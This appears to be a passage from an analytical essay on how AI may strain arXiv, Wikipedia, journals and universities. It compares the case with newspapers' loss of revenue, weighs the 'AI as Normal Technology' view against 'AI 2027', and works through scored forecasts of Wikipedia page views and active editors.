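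On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month, including rejected ones, and called the limit a stopgap. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is a short test, but the result isn't surprising, because the rule doesn't limit the number of submitters. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would produce 42,152.

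Avasthi (2026) criticizes the cap, arguing that volunteer moderators' time now limits how much science enters the record, even though people working with AI can get from a question to a result in days. Avasthi is right about this limit, but removing the cap would not remove it, because somebody would still have to work out which of the extra papers were sound.

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) describes a one-year ban that arXiv introduced in May for authors who submit AI-written text without checking it. In another version of the article, the research integrity specialist Reese Richardson links the ban to a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. Richardson doubted that punishment would work at that scale.

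AI has brought arXiv more work without more income, but it has not taken away the server's users. This is unlike what happened to newspapers, and a forecaster who watched only for falling demand would have missed it.

### The argument from the earlier cases

Someone who expects AI to do to these institutions what the web did to newspapers is relying on four premises:

1. One part of the bundle brings in the money that supports the rest.
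2. AI can supply that part much more cheaply.
3. The people who pay will accept the cheaper version.
4. The institution can't find other income in time.

Newspapers met all four conditions once classified advertising moved online. Record labels met the first three, but subscriptions eventually replaced the lost income. Universities survived online courses because few payers accepted the courses in place of a degree.

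Most of the disagreement about universities and journals should therefore be about what payers will accept. AI already explains calculus cheaply, and a better model would do little to settle whether employers will hire someone who learned it without a degree. Employers could change their minds quickly if they found a test they trusted more than grades.

For Wikipedia, the uncertain premise is that fewer visits would mean less income. Readers have shown that they will accept an answer from an AI summary, but donors do not pay per visit, and the site also has an endowment.

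Even if all four premises hold, the institution would probably shrink for years before it closed, as many newspapers have.

### Why AI might be different

The web distributed what people wrote, whereas AI can also do the writing, so it can compete with authors as well as publishers. Encarta undercut *Britannica*, but Microsoft still had to license an encyclopedia to make it, and Wikipedia needed volunteers. A chatbot can produce a passable article on a subject nobody has written up, so text becomes almost unlimited while checking it remains scarce. That could help institutions with a reputation for checking, if somebody pays them for it. As arXiv's position shows, an institution can become more necessary and more overworked at the same time.

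Another difference is that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted earlier digital technologies, though this is disputed. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. According to a company blog, Big Red Jelly, Stanford's 2026 AI Index estimated that 53% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, well ahead of personal computers and the internet at the same point. If people change their habits several times faster than they did in the 2000s, institutions will have less time to cut costs and find new income, and the rule that closures come later than forecast may be weaker.

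AI models also depend on the institutions they may weaken, since they learn from encyclopedias, journals and library collections and cite them in their answers. Optimists hope that AI companies will have to pay to keep these sources going. The earlier cases give mixed support. Napster's users depended on record labels and paid them nothing, while streaming services pay because copyright law lets the labels refuse to license their music. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its articles free. Dependence alone therefore doesn't bring in money. Craigslist is no guide to what happens when a substitute takes income from its own supplier, because it needed nothing from newspapers.

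### The case that AI will spread like earlier technologies

The best-known argument for reasoning from the past is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word does not mean minor. They argue that methods are invented, built into products and adopted at different speeds, so the economic and social effects take decades even if the methods improve quickly. Narayanan's slides on the same argument, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use the electrification of factories as the model.

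They restated the case in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that organisations and laws can hold back a technology however good it becomes, and give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment. They also dismiss the comparison between ChatGPT and Instagram, because a chatbot is useful on the first day, whereas a social network is of little use until one's friends have joined. ChatGPT, they note, had only about 200 million users a year after it reached 100 million.

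That last point has held up poorly, since ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by the autumn of 2026. Their figures on how much people use AI are harder to dismiss, though now more than two years old. In a passage that the blogger oliviahelens reprints in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), they accept a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but add that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

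oliviahelens replies that they chose the wrong reference class. Social media, search and smartphones would be closer comparisons than personal computers, and all three took off in years. The blogger also argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions rather than about AI, and that reasoning from continuity, taken to its limit, would rule out any change larger than those before it. This last objection is fair, but it can't establish that AI is the exception.

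The dispute about speed matters less here than it seems to, because it conflates institutions with individuals, who can change faster. A university may need twenty years to reorganise its teaching around AI, and Furze is probably right about schools. But Wikipedia's readers changed their habits before Wikipedia reorganised, and newspapers lost most of their classified revenue within about seven years, while publishers were still working out how to run a website. Slow institutional change therefore protects organisations that other institutions fund, such as journals and public universities, but offers little protection to those whose users or customers can leave individually.

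Narayanan and Kapoor's view of research is also relevant to journals. In September 2026 Narayanan wrote that companies where AI writes nearly all the code still need software engineers and release software only moderately faster than before. Narayanan expects people to keep the tasks that are hard to specify. Narayanan adds that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that AI may make this worse if everyone relies on similar models and has similar ideas. On this view, the doubling of submissions to arXiv is poor evidence that the rate of discovery has also doubled.

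The opposing camp includes *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement by both groups in Asterisk, says the *AI 2027* group expects AI to transform the world radically within the next decade. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, are sceptical of such visions, in which AI dissolves human institutions and leaves only progress.

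One AI forecast fits the earlier record whichever side is right. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the writers of *AI 2027*, published "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor judge that it was remarkably accurate about the technology but got the social effects wrong, even in direction, and say that Kokotajlo conceded this. Forecasters of electronic newspapers in the 1990s also got the technology largely right and the social effects wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast is hard to score, since they expect 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025" and give no measure. They admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. Averaging their forecast with that of *AI 2027* would therefore give a middling outcome that neither side expects.

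### Rewriting "AI will kill encyclopedias"

People viewed about 8% fewer Wikipedia pages in the spring and summer of 2025 than a year earlier. If page views keep falling by 8% a year, they will halve in about 8.3 years. At 16% a year, they would halve in about 4 years.

| Yearly fall | Views halve after | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Reaches zero if the loss is a fixed number of views |
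|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8.3 years | 43% | 19% | After 12.5 years |
| 16% | 4.0 years | 17% | 3% | After 6.25 years |

Newspaper forecasters were wrong both when they assumed a gentle decline would continue and when they assumed the losses of 2009 would continue, so there is little reason to assume that a steady 8% rate will last. The dates in the last column are even less reliable, since a website with very few readers can stay online for decades.

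"AI will kill encyclopedias" is also unclear about what dies. It could mean that readers leave, that volunteers or money run out, or that the site closes. A version about readers that somebody could score would be:

There is a 20% probability that people will view fewer than half as many Wikipedia pages in 2031 as in 2026. This forecast covers all languages and uses the Wikimedia Foundation's count, with bots removed in the same way for both years.

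The forecast uses 2026 as its base year because disguised bots may have inflated the 2024 counts. It is void if the foundation stops publishing comparable figures.

Halving in five years requires an average fall of 12.9% a year. Assuming the average is equally likely to be anything from 2% (if the effect of AI summaries fades) to 16% (twice the recent rate), the chance that it exceeds 12.9% is about 22% (3.1 ÷ 14). Publishers lost a third of their Google visits in a single year, so the top of the range may be too low. But the dates in forecasts of collapse have usually been too early, which is a reason to lower the estimate. Neither point is precise enough to move the estimate far from 20%.

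The probability is a judgement, and one outcome can't show whether it was a good one. If such judgements are good, about twenty of every hundred forecasts made at 20% should come true.

The rewritten forecast deliberately leaves out AI, so it would still come true if page views halved because young people prefer video. The cause of the fall would need a separate test, such as another comparison between language editions.

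The number of volunteers needs a separate forecast, because volunteers could stay after most readers had left. English Wikipedia had 37,167 active editors in May 2026. There is perhaps a 5% chance that it will have fewer than half that many in December 2031. In its worst decline so far, from 2007 to 2014, it lost about 45% of its active editors, so a fall of more than half by 2031 would have to be both faster and deeper.
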